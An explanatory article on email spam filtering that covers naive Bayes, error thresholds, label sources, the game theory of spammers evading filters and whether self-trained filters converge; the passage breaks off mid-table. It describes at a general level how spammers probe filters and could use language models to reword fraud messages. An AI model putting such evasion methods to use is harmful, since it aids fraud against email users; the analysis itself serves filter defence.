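# AI-written spam against AI spam filters, and whether a filter can learn from its own feedback

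## How spam filters learn and how spammers adapt

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud the recipient. Email providers separate it from legitimate mail with a filter, the whole system that decides whether a message reaches the inbox. Part of that system is a text classifier, a program that learns which features distinguish spam from legitimate mail, using messages that people have already labelled. Spammers learn too, since they can see which messages arrive, which links people click and which messages bring in money, and they change the next batch accordingly. How well either side learns depends on the feedback it receives. Language models, which write fluent text on request, have made spam cheap to produce and vary, and providers can also use them to judge incoming mail.

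Phishing messages impersonate someone the recipient trusts in order to obtain credentials or money. Business email compromise is a targeted fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, a page from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre for internet crime, describes a typical case in which the criminal first takes over a real business account. Such messages often go to a single person, so they are not spam in the strict sense, but the same filters have to stop them. IC3 put reported losses from business email compromise at $3 billion for 2025. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) gives the total for all internet crime as nearly $21 billion.

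### A filter that counts words

The simplest learned classifier that works well on email is naive Bayes, which Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, were among the first to apply to spam. Training it is a matter of counting. Suppose a provider has 1,000 messages that people labelled as spam and 1,000 that they labelled as legitimate, and looks up how many messages in each pile contain three particular words. (The counts here are invented.)

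| Word | Spam messages with the word | Legitimate messages with the word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| account | 300 | 150 | 2 |
| tonight | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

A new message arrives containing all three. The calculation starts from the odds that any message is spam before anyone has looked at its words. If half of all mail is spam, those odds are 1 to 1. The classifier then multiplies by the ratio for each word:

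odds of spam = 1 × 20 × 2 × 0.2 = 8

The odds that the message is spam are 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89. "Prize" is strong evidence of spam and "account" is weak evidence. "Tonight" is more common in letters between friends, so it cuts the odds to a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if words turn up independently of one another within each pile, and the method is called "naive" because it assumes they do. In fact, a message with "prize" in it is more likely to contain "winner" too, so the classifier counts nearly the same clue twice. This tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1. Sahami and colleagues did not believe that their classifier's probabilities were very accurate, but still found them good enough to sort mail by.

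The programmer Paul Graham popularized the method in *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). His filter counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, including headers, and judged each new message by the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from 0.5. One unusual spam contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a probability of 0.99, along with several innocent words such as "shortest" and "sorry". Its combined probability was 0.9027, just above the filter's threshold of 0.9. Overall, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. However, Graham trained and tested it on his own mail, in which the name of the programming language Lisp was almost enough to get a message through, and a provider with millions of customers has no such word to rely on.

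### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A filter treats a message as spam when the estimated probability that it is spam exceeds a threshold. Whatever the threshold, the filter will misclassify some messages. A false positive is a legitimate message treated as spam, and a false negative is a spam message delivered to the inbox.

If nine messages each score 8 to 1, like the one above, and the odds are accurate, eight are spam and one is legitimate. With a threshold of 0.5, all nine go to the spam folder, so the filter catches eight spams but makes one false positive. With a threshold of 0.9, all nine reach the inbox, which gives no false positives and eight false negatives. No threshold sorts all nine correctly, because they have the same score. The filter would need better evidence to give the legitimate message a different score from the other eight.

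Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If *p* is the probability that a message is spam, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive, and delivering it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative

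A threshold of 0.9 therefore suits someone who thinks a lost message is nine times as bad as a delivered spam. That is close to Graham's view that for most users it is "an order of magnitude worse". Sahami and colleagues used 0.999, which implies a ratio of 999. Graham also doubled every word's count in legitimate mail as a further precaution. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, took this to mean that a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative, but the effect is larger because doubling halves each word's spam-to-legitimate ratio separately. In the three-word example, it would reduce the odds of spam from 8:1 to 1:1.

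Providers fear false positives because the recipient may never find out about them. According to *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, the expected harm depends on how likely the filter is to misjudge a particular message, how likely the user is to retrieve it, and how much it was worth. Users become less likely to retrieve messages as filters improve. Graham predicted that people with a very good filter would stop checking what it caught, and Jackson (2007), a Gmail product manager, describes doing exactly that in the post *How our spam filter works*. The Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen took the fact that users rarely check their spam folder as a sign of high precision. It is some evidence, but people who never look would behave the same way whether or not the folder held anything they wanted. In July 2015 Google said that its filter wrongly caught 0.05 percent of wanted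 mail, or one message in 2,000, according to eWeek's *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts*. That figure counts only the mistakes that Google had some way of noticing.

### Evidence that does not depend on wording

Sahami and colleagues also showed that a filter improves when it uses more than the text of a message. Using words alone, their classifier caught 94.3 percent of the spam in a test set and wrongly blocked 6.6 percent of the legitimate mail. They then added about 35 typical phrases and about 20 other features, such as the type of domain the sender wrote from, whether the message came through a mailing list, and the time of day. The catch rate, meaning the share of spam that a filter stops, rose to 98.3 percent, and the classifier no longer blocked any legitimate mail. The test set had only 251 messages, mostly spam, so the test could easily have missed a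 false positive rate of a percent or two. Most of the improvement came from the non-textual features, which matter more when a spammer can easily reword a message.

Sender reputation is the record of what a server or domain has sent before. Google lists characteristics of the IP address (the numerical address of the sending machine) and of the domain among Gmail's signals. Volume is another signal, since a new domain that suddenly sends a million messages doesn't look like a new business writing to its first customers. Links matter because most spam has to lead the reader somewhere. Graham expected that filtering would eventually reduce spam to a bland sentence and a web address, so the filter's decision would depend on the address.

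Three standards let the receiving provider check the domain in a sender's address. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature that ties a message to a domain. Neither one by itself protects the address that the reader sees in the "From" line, and a criminal can pass both checks by using their own domain. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) adds this protection by passing a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can also ask receivers to treat failures as suspicious or to reject them. Gmail requires SPF and DKIM, and also requires DMARC for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day, according to Twilio, which sells email delivery.

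These standards establish who sent a message, but not whether anyone should trust it. Herr and Levine (2026) warn in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current text of the standard, that a pass does not guarantee a message is safe or wanted. DMARC does not cover lookalike domains or a false name displayed beside a real address. A fraudulent invoice sent from a supplier's hijacked account will normally pass all three checks and come from a sender with a good reputation.

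### Where labels come from

A classifier learns from labels, which are judgements that a message is spam or legitimate. Ordinary users are the largest source of labels. Google's *Gmail spam and authentication* asks people to mark the spam that reaches their inbox, so that Gmail can recognise similar messages. Graham proposed two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, with everything the user did not delete as spam counted as legitimate. This is convenient, but any unreported spam would train the filter to accept similar messages.

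Providers and security companies also keep trap addresses, which no real person uses, so nearly anything sent to them is unsolicited. These quickly provide fairly clean examples of spam, but no examples of legitimate mail, and they miss fraud aimed at a particular employee. Paid raters can judge difficult cases with some care, but they are slow and have to read other people's mail. Some providers, including Hotmail, have asked users to judge a sample of their own messages. The newest source of labels is another model that judges each message. It is fast and cheap, but it can repeat the same mistake across every similar message.

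Even careful people mislabel some mail. William Yerazunis, a specialist in text classification, sorted his own mail correctly 99.84 percent of the time, according to American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007). This was one expert with his own inbox, where he knew the senders and what he had signed up for. His error rate of 0.16 percent was still more than three times the 0.05 percent that Google reported for wrongly caught mail, so mistakes in the labels can outnumber the mistakes that the provider is trying to measure.

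### Why yesterday's labels go stale

Labels also become outdated as spam and legitimate mail change over time, which is called concept drift. Fawcett showed that several things drift at once, including the proportion of spam. In a month of mail recorded by Kristian Eide, the daily share of spam ranged from 32 to 90 percent. In the worked example above, that change alone would raise the same message's spam probability from 0.79 to 0.99, across Graham's threshold.

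The subject matter changes as well. Fawcett tested which words in one recipient's spam from 2002 appeared significantly more often each week than their average for the year. Words such as "free" and "click" kept coming back. "Christmas" surged late in the year, and words from a scam about Nigerian bank accounts surged in a single week in spring. A filter trained in one month would have learned clues that were useless a few months later, even if no spammer had tried to evade it.

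Many spammers tried evasion, which means changing a message so that an existing filter misjudges it. In 2003, 5 percent of the spam sent to Hotmail used one method of disguising letters. Filters learned to detect it, and by 2004 it had vanished, while the use of a second disguise that was harder to detect rose from 7 to 15 percent. Evasion can also backfire. Graham pointed out that once a filter has seen a word with a digit in place of a letter a few times, that spelling is far stronger evidence of spam than the plain word. Spammers may also attempt poisoning, which means planting messages in the training data so that the next filter is worse.

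When spammers had to vary their wording themselves, they seem to have done so slowly enough for a regularly retrained filter to keep up. For his *American Scientist* article, Brian Hayes collected 113 spellings of "Viagra" from about 10,000 messages and searched for them in 88,324 spams received over three years. A typical disguised spelling went out repeatedly for a few months and then went unused for a while. Very few spellings appeared only once, whereas most would have if software had been inventing a new one for each recipient. The ordinary spelling was the most common. Hayes inferred that a few individuals were behind most of these messages. The pattern suggests that people were reusing spellings they already had, although one inbox is thin evidence about an industry.

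### The sender's loop and the filter's loop

Spammers work in a loop of sending a batch, observing what happens, revising the message or the list of recipients, and sending again. Delivery is the quickest result to observe, since a spammer can open an account with the provider and see where a test message lands. Clicks take longer to observe but are more informative, and payments are the most informative. The conversion rate, which is the share of messages sent that end in a payment, is very low. Graham put the response rate for spam at 15 per million at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a catalogue sent by post.

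The filter's loop also has four steps: classify the incoming mail, collect labels for some of it, retrain the classifier, and classify again. A large provider has a considerable advantage because it sees mail to all of its customers, so a few early reports can protect everyone who has yet to receive the same message. But if all customers share a filter, a spammer who gets past it in a test account has probably got past it everywhere, which is why Graham wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail.

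The two feedback loops differ most in the kind of feedback they rely on. Spammers learn from payments, which are rare but measure exactly what they want and need no interpretation. The provider wants to know whether a message was spam, and because no event settles that, someone has to judge. The judgement can be wrong in ways that favour the sender. People report newsletters that they signed up for and have grown tired of, and those taken in by a phishing message don't report it because they believe it is legitimate. The most successful frauds are therefore among the least likely to be labelled correctly, at least until the victims notice that money is missing.

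Filters and spammers have both changed their methods several times. The first filters used rules that users wrote by hand. In an example from American Scientist, a rule against "Free softwares!!" in a subject line failed as soon as somebody advertised "Cheap softwares!!" Two papers on learned filters appeared at the same conference in 1998, one of them by Sahami and colleagues. Graham's 2002 essay made the idea much more widely known, though he admitted in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that he had heard about the earlier work only from readers. Providers later moved to more powerful classifiers. Gmail was using a neural network by 2015, and Kumaran wrote in *Spam does not bring us joy* (2019) that Google's machine-learning models helped to block more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. Language models came next. According to CU Times, the FBI's report for 2025 was its first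 with a section on fraud involving AI, covering 22,364 complaints, and it described criminals using chat tools to write official-sounding messages for business email compromise.

Graham argued that a spammer could beat a learned filter only by making spam indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which he thought would be a severe constraint because spam is mostly sales pitches. But a request to pay an invoice into a new account contains no sales pitch. A language model can write one in the style of any supplier and word it differently for every recipient, and the spammer can use software to keep the versions that get through or get paid. The provider can also automate training by using the verdicts of the filter, or of another model, as labels for the next round. The spammer would still learn from actual payments, which no model's verdict can change. Whether the filter can also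 learn without people depends on whether anything outside the models would reveal their mistakes.

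## Game theory of the contest between spammer and filter

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on each other, as when a spammer's best message depends on the filter and the best filter depends on what spammers send. Researchers have used it to work out how little effort a spammer needs to disguise a message, how many test messages that takes, and whether a filter eventually stops changing if the provider keeps retraining it on the spam sent in response to it.

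### The cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spammer who alters messages to get past a naive Bayes filter and knows all of the filter's probabilities. Each change brings the spammer some loss, such as a weaker sales pitch, and delivery brings a certain gain. The spammer looks for the set of changes that gets the message past the filter with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from delivery.

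Suppose a spam message contains "prize" and "account" but not "tonight". If a missing word also counts as a clue, the invented word counts from the earlier example give odds of about 42 to 1 that the message is spam. The filter blocks anything above 9 to 1. Suppose delivery is worth 4 units.

| Change | Odds of spam afterwards | Cost | Delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0 | No |
| Drop "account" | 17 | 2 | No |
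| Add "tonight" | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Drop "prize" | 1.7 | 5 | Yes |

The spammer adds "tonight" and comes out 3 units ahead. Without that option the spammer would give up, because dropping "prize" costs more than delivery is worth. For longer messages it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication of odds into addition. The spammer's problem is then to minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to

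total reduction in log odds ≥ log odds of the message − log odds at the threshold

The provider can allow for this behaviour by considering that a message with all three words may have had only "prize" and "account" before the spammer added "tonight". On the invented counts, 0.06 percent of spam has all three words before any disguise, and 5.94 percent has only "prize" and "account". Once spammers add "tonight" to the second group, 6 percent of spam has all three words, compared with 0.0075 percent of legitimate mail. The odds that such a message is spam rise from 8 to 1 to 800 to 1, so the disguise becomes strong evidence of spam.

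The filter can also be more lenient with messages that contain only "prize" and "account", since a competent spammer would have disguised them. Legitimate messages of that kind are 19 times as common as legitimate messages with all three words, so the filter produces fewer false positives. But spam that hasn't been disguised would now get through.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost one for each word changed. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when they were undisguised, all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. The filter that allowed for disguises missed 93 when words could be added and 164 when they could only be swapped, with no more than one false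 positive. However, the simulated spammer did exactly what the filter's designers had assumed, and chose changes that would beat ordinary naive Bayes. The method also needs the correct penalty for each change the spammer can make, and training data that no spammer has touched.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds, the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added innocent words, which became common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, which made them look innocent again.

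### How many test messages a spammer needs

Real spammers can't look up a filter's probabilities, so they have to learn what they can from test messages. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how many tests it takes to find a good disguise against a linear filter. Such a filter adds up a weight for each feature of a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes is a linear filter when its odds are expressed as logarithms.

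The spammer only needs to find a message that gets through with close to the smallest possible change, which doesn't require recovering all the weights. Lowd and Meek proved that if the features can take any numerical value, the spammer can get as close to that minimum as desired, using a number of tests that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. If each feature is the presence or absence of a word, and all changes count equally, they proved that the spammer can find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

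In the proof for words, the spammer starts from a legitimate message that gets through and gradually makes it more like the spam. Each step removes one difference from the spam, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the result still gets through. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice the minimum number of differences. If a message with fewer than half as many differences could get through, its most useful difference would help more than the two least useful differences in the current message combined, so the spammer could still replace those two with it.

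Lowd and Meek then simulated the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. Against naive Bayes, an attack with a dictionary of 23,000 words typically found a disguise of 23 changes after 261,000 tests. With only the 1,000 most common words, the disguise took 34 changes but only 25,000 tests. In every set-up, the median number of changes was within 17 percent of the minimum, and no disguise took more than 1.5 times the minimum. These figures exclude the runs in which the method failed to start, which were 16 percent of those against naive Bayes and 28 percent of those against the other filter. But Lowd and Meek had chosen a method that was easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer with some knowledge of email could succeed with far fewer tests.

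Whether so many tests are worthwhile depends on how long the disguise keeps working. Let *Q* be the number of tests and *c* the cost of each one. Let *N* be the number of messages that the spammer can send before the filter changes, *d* the increase in the share delivered, and *v* the average profit from a delivered message. Testing pays if

*Q* × *c* < *N* × *d* × *v*

Suppose that 25,000 tests cost a tenth of a cent each, or $25, and that the disguise raises the delivered share by half. With Graham's figure of 15 responses per million messages and an invented profit of $20 per response, *v* is $0.0003. A spammer who can send a million messages before the filter changes earns an extra $150, or $125 after paying for the tests. One who can send only 100,000 earns an extra $15 and loses $10 overall. Frequent retraining can therefore help even if the new filter is no more accurate, provided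 that it makes different mistakes. Lowd and Meek left open how much of what a spammer learns about a filter still applies after retraining. If retraining barely changes most of the weights, *N* covers many rounds of retraining.

*N* is also larger when many people share a filter. For that reason, Wittel and Wu thought in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that an attack by the programmer John Graham-Cumming might be worth the effort against a large group but not against a single user. Graham-Cumming had found words that got spam past one particular filter.

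### A filter designed for the response

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had the provider move first. The provider commits to a filter, the senders observe it, and they alter their messages in response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The senders minimise

cost of being blocked + ρ × size of the changes

where ρ (rho) is the price of making changes, and their size is the average squared distance between the original messages and the altered ones. The provider chooses the filter that will do best after the senders have responded.

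A more pessimistic provider could assume that spammers want to damage the filter as much as possible. Brückner and Scheffer objected that fraudsters want profit, which isn't the exact opposite of what the provider wants, so preparing for the worst case can make the filter less accurate without any benefit. The provider could instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. In the version they compared, both sides choose at once, which is unrealistic if spammers can test the filter first.

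In one form of the Stackelberg filter, training pushes spam further above the threshold than it pushes legitimate mail below it, which leaves a margin for the spammer's changes. The margin is wider when those changes are easier to make.

Brückner and Scheffer tested several filters on four collections of email, the largest with 169,612 messages from 2007 to 2010. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages and tested it on later mail, split into 20 chronological slices per collection. They scored the filters on a combination of the share of blocked messages that were spam and the share of spam that was blocked. Across the 80 slices, the best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard classifier, in 57 and significantly worse in 5. It beat a filter based on the Nash equilibrium in 16 slices and lost to it in 14. Modelling the spammer's response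 clearly helped, but whether the two sides moved in turn or at once in the model made little difference.

The advantage nearly disappeared on a collection that covered only a few months, where the spam had little time to change. It also shrank as the training set grew, while the extra computing time increased, so a provider with billions of messages might gain much less. More importantly, the spammers who wrote the test mail had never encountered these filters, so the results don't show how a Stackelberg filter would fare against someone trying to beat it, only that it held up better over time than an ordinary one.

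### Whether repeated retraining settles

Most providers retrain their filters on recent mail rather than solving a game before choosing one. Spammers have already adapted that mail to the previous filter, and they adapt again after the retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this process settles. The theory covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, including credit scores that lead applicants to alter their finances.

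Write θ (theta) for the filter's settings and *D*(θ) for the mail that arrives once those settings are in use. The loss is a numerical measure of the filter's errors. Each retraining chooses

next θ = the settings with the lowest average loss on *D*(current θ)

Whether this converges depends on three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the mail to the filter. If the settings change by one unit, the mail changes by at most ε. The measure of change is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that messages would have to move, in terms of their features, to turn one body of mail into the other.
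- β (beta) limits how strongly the data can push on the settings. If a message changes by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.
- γ (gamma) is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best settings, so new data can't move them far.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that each retraining multiplies the distance from the settled filter by at most εβ/γ. The filter therefore converges to a single stable point if

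ε < γ/β, or equivalently εβ/γ < 1

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with a single setting, whose next value is exactly εβ/γ times its current value. Starting from 1, the value grows in one of the two cases below and shrinks in the other.

| εβ/γ | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 6.19 |

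With a ratio of 0.5, the filter's setting settles at 0. With a ratio of 1.2, each retraining moves it further from 0 until it reaches the software's limit. In this example the mail moves in the same direction as the filter, but spammers usually move away from whatever the filter penalises. The setting then changes sign at each retraining. With a ratio of 0.5 it goes 1, −0.5, 0.25 and settles at 0, while with 1.2 it goes 1, −1.2, 1.44 and swings more widely each time.

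A filter can diverge when the ratio is 1 or more, but it doesn't have to. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation with data on 18,357 borrowers who could adjust three features of their finances. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but didn't settle when it was large. They also tried adjusting the model by one small step per round. No value of ε in that test met the corresponding condition, but the model still converged when ε was small.

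The theorem also requires that small changes to the filter cause only small changes in the mail, which isn't true if spammers abandon a trick the moment it stops working. Suppose all spam uses a trick when the filter gives that trick a weight below one half, and none does otherwise. If each retraining sets the weight to the share of spam that used the trick in the previous round, the weight alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game has a similar cycle. The theorem also doesn't cover most neural networks, because their loss lacks the required curvature.

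### Why a stable filter may be a bad one

A stable filter is the best one for the mail that arrives while it is in use, but another filter might do better overall by leading people to send mail that is easier to sort. For example, suppose a filter blocks every invoice from a small business, and small businesses stop emailing invoices as a result. Any that still arrive are fraudulent, so a filter retrained on this mail will keep blocking them. The filter is stable even though its users can no longer get real invoices from small businesses by email.

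Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable and the best settings are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when a message changes by one unit. This guarantees that the two are close only when *L* and ε are small. In Miller and colleagues' example, the loss after the mail changes in response to the filter is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If γ is 1 and εβ/γ is 0.8, the loss is −0.3θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining converges to 0, the worst possible setting. The same happens whenever the ratio εβ/γ is between 0.5 and 1. If the mail moves in the opposite direction, the loss becomes (γ/2 + εβ)θ² and 0 is the best setting. A provider therefore can't tell whether its filter has settled on a good setting just from seeing it settle.

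*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that a provider can test whether a filter is stable using only that filter and the mail that results from it. Finding the best filter is harder, because the provider would have to know what mail would result from every other filter.

Recent work has mostly extended the conditions for convergence. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data of which only a part responds to the model. If at least a share α of the data never responds, the condition loosens to

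ε < γ/((1 − α)β)

Most legitimate mail doesn't change to suit the filter, which helps the filter settle. α is the lowest share of such unresponsive mail in any round. If α is half, a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and the filter settles. But on the worst day in the month of mail that Fawcett described, only 10 percent was legitimate, which would reduce 1.2 only to 1.08, still above 1.

Older training data can also help. According to *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), retraining on up to five rounds of data can guarantee convergence in at least as many cases as using the latest round alone, but the guarantee covers fewer cases with more than five. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) shows that retraining that guards against errors in the estimated data converges to the neighbourhood of a stable point, though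 convergence does not guarantee that the stable point is a good one.

### What a language model changes

A language model makes it much easier to change a message without changing its meaning. In the three-word example, dropping "prize" cost 5 units because the message no longer advertised the prize. If a model can make the same offer in other words for 1 unit, that disguise becomes worthwhile. The simulated spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment could replace only one word at a time, with a synonym from a fixed list. Even so, the filter that allowed for disguises missed more spam when the spammer used synonyms than when it added words. A model that can rewrite whole sentences has many more versions to choose from.

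Brückner and Scheffer's model gives an idea of how strongly spammers might respond if messages became easier to change. Senders changed an average of 1.7 words per spam message when ρ was set to 1,024, and 32 words when it was set to 4. Even at the lower setting, legitimate messages changed by only about 3 words, because their senders already wanted the same result as the recipient.

Retraining can also fail to settle when features become easier to change. In the loan simulation, the penalty for changing a feature is proportional to 1/ε, so halving every penalty doubles ε. A filter with a ratio of 0.6, which would have settled, then has a ratio of 1.2 and may not settle. This applies only to features that have become easier to change. A language model doesn't reduce the price of an established domain or a hijacked business account, and a fraudster still needs somewhere to receive the money.

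The effect on testing is less clear. Software could already generate thousands of test messages in 2005, and a language model doesn't provide the accounts needed to send and receive them. It probably still helps, because a spammer can screen drafts privately with a model or a home-made copy of the filter, and send only the most promising ones to a real account. This would reduce *Q* in the inequality above. If 2,500 tests were enough instead of 25,000, a disguise would pay for itself after about 17,000 messages rather than 167,000, and the provider would have to retrain ten times as often to make testing unprofitable.

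### Many spammers, reputation and delay

These models have only one spammer, or treat all senders as one. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues found more variety among spammers. They ran 2.2 million spam messages, collected by trap addresses between 1998 and 2010, through six releases of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hand-written rules. The new rules in each release generally matched less spam as time passed. One trick for hiding text in a message's formatting declined after SpamAssassin began to detect it in 2004. But illegal characters in subject lines, which the 2003 release could detect, soon became more common again and declined only after 2008. About 60 percent of the spam from 2010 best matched the newest set of rules, and the rest best matched older sets.

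This only weakly supports the idea that spammers respond to filters, because the developers wrote each release to catch the spam of the time, and some of those tricks would have gone out of fashion anyway. The evidence that spammers differ is stronger, and their differences can steady the filter's weight. In the example where the weight went 1, 0, 1, 0, all spammers switched at the same moment. If instead the share of spam with the trick falls steadily from 75 percent at a weight of 0 to 25 percent at a weight of 1, the weight goes 1, 0.25, 0.625, 0.44 and settles at one half. If spammers come to rely on the same few language models and tools, they may respond more alike, which would reduce this steadying effect.

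The models also omit sender reputation. Lowd and Meek's spammer can send 261,000 test messages without consequences, whereas a real provider would probably notice a new account that received so much spam, or block the server that sent it. Each test would then affect the next one's chance of getting through, which makes testing harder than the theory implies.

The speed of spammers' response also affects whether the filter settles. Perdomo and colleagues' theory assumes that spammers finish responding before the provider retrains. If they get only halfway to their new tactics in that time, half of the old pattern remains, and the case that multiplied the setting by −1.2 now multiplies it by 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.1. The filter then settles quickly. The swings grow only if spammers get more than about 91 percent of the way. Slow spammers may therefore have helped keep filters steady, and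 automation could end that effect by speeding up their response. With a multiplier of +1.2, the setting would still diverge if spammers were slow, but more gradually.

No one can yet say which of these cases describes email. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no real-world dataset that records how people respond to a series of deployed models, and most experiments in this area add an invented response to ordinary data. Without such records, a mail provider has no measured value of ε to put into the formula.

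The theorem also assumes that the provider learns the correct label of every message before it retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that a reliable automatic source of labels would make the classifier unnecessary. In email the feedback is one-sided because labels arrive only for messages the filter delivered. A provider could therefore meet the condition for convergence and still settle on a filter that keeps blocking mail people wanted.

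## What a filter can learn from its own decisions

A provider that retrains its filter every day needs new labels every day, and the easiest to get are the filter's own decisions. In self-training, the provider labels every blocked message as spam and every delivered message as legitimate, then trains the next filter on these labels as if people had assigned them.

### How self-training entrenches a mistake

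Suppose spammers start using a word that carries no weight in the filter. In one week it occurs in 1,000 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. The filter blocks 100 of the spam messages because of other clues, and delivers the remaining 900 along with all the legitimate mail. Its own labels for messages with the word are then

100 spam, and 900 + 100 = 1,000 legitimate

In reality the word is ten times as common in spam, but according to these labels it is ten times as common in legitimate mail. (This assumes that the filter labelled equal numbers of messages as spam and legitimate overall.)

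After retraining, the filter treats the word as evidence that a message is legitimate. Suppose the other clues in each of the 100 blocked messages gave odds of 50 to 1 that it was spam, and the filter blocks anything above 9 to 1. A naive Bayes filter now multiplies those odds by 0.1, which leaves 5 to 1, so it delivers these messages too. If the same mail arrives the next week, the filter labels all 1,100 messages as legitimate. The provider can't discover the problem by checking the filter against these labels, because they are copied from the filter's verdicts and always agree with them.

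Whether self-training goes wrong like this depends on how much of the spam with the new word the filter already blocks for other reasons.

| Spam blocked, out of 1,000 | Labelled spam | Labelled legitimate | Ratio (true ratio: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 550 | 550 | 550 | 1 |
| 900 | 900 | 200 | 4.5 |
| 990 | 990 | 110 | 9 |

If the filter already blocks 90 percent of these messages because of their links or senders, self-training correctly makes the word a sign of spam, which helps the filter catch the rest. If it blocks less than 55 percent, self-training wrongly makes the word a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers who test their messages will mostly send ones that the filter misses, so evasion tends to produce the harmful cases.

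A common precaution is to train only on messages that the filter scores with confidence. This excludes borderline messages, but well-disguised spam can still get a confidently low score.

### Tests of self-training on real mail

In a 2006 competition at the machine-learning conference ECML/PKDD, self-training and related methods seemed to work well. Entrants trained filters on public collections of labelled mail, then used them to sort other people's unlabelled inboxes. The score was based on how often a filter rated a randomly chosen spam message as less likely to be spam than a randomly chosen legitimate one. This error rate was about 15 percent for ordinary filters and about 5 percent for the best entries, which also learned from the unlabelled mail.

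Mojdeh and Cormack (2008) tried to reproduce this with mail from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research evaluations, but self-training produced worse filters than the labelled mail alone. *Personal Email Spam Filtering with Minimal User Interaction* (Mojdeh, 2012) describes the competition's mail as somewhat unrealistic. Exactly half of the training messages were spam, and the organisers had assembled them from unrelated sources such as newsletters and blacklisted servers. Good filters at TREC had a ranking error of about 0.01 percent, so the competition's winners did very badly by comparison.

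Only one method that used unlabelled mail beat its ordinary counterpart on the TREC messages, and only when the training mail came from different people and a different period than the test mail. Unlabelled mail may therefore help most when a filter starts out poorly suited to the mail it has to sort. A provider's filter has already learned from its own customers' mail, so it has less to gain and more to lose. The classifiers tested were small by current standards, and a larger model might learn more from unlabelled messages. But the reversal in the worked example would happen with a classifier of any size that accepted the wrong label for most of the messages containing the new word.

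### Learning from a different filter

A filter can also train on another filter's verdicts. Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, tested this on 123,100 messages from a 2008 filtering contest and on 266,424 messages that one person received over nine months. They trained new filters on the verdicts of three existing filters, without marking which verdicts were wrong. For comparison, they trained another filter on a small number of labels from people, which they simulated for the contest mail.

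The table gives the percentage of spam that each filter missed. Within each row, all the filters had the same false positive rate.

| Existing filter | Existing filter's misses | Naive Bayes trained on its verdicts | Logistic regression trained on its verdicts | Filter trained on people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop plug-in | 6.64 | 0.29 | 5.98 | 0.04 |
| Webmail service | 0.81 | 0.14 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
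| SpamAssassin | 16.70 | 18.86 | 31.36 | 0.65 |

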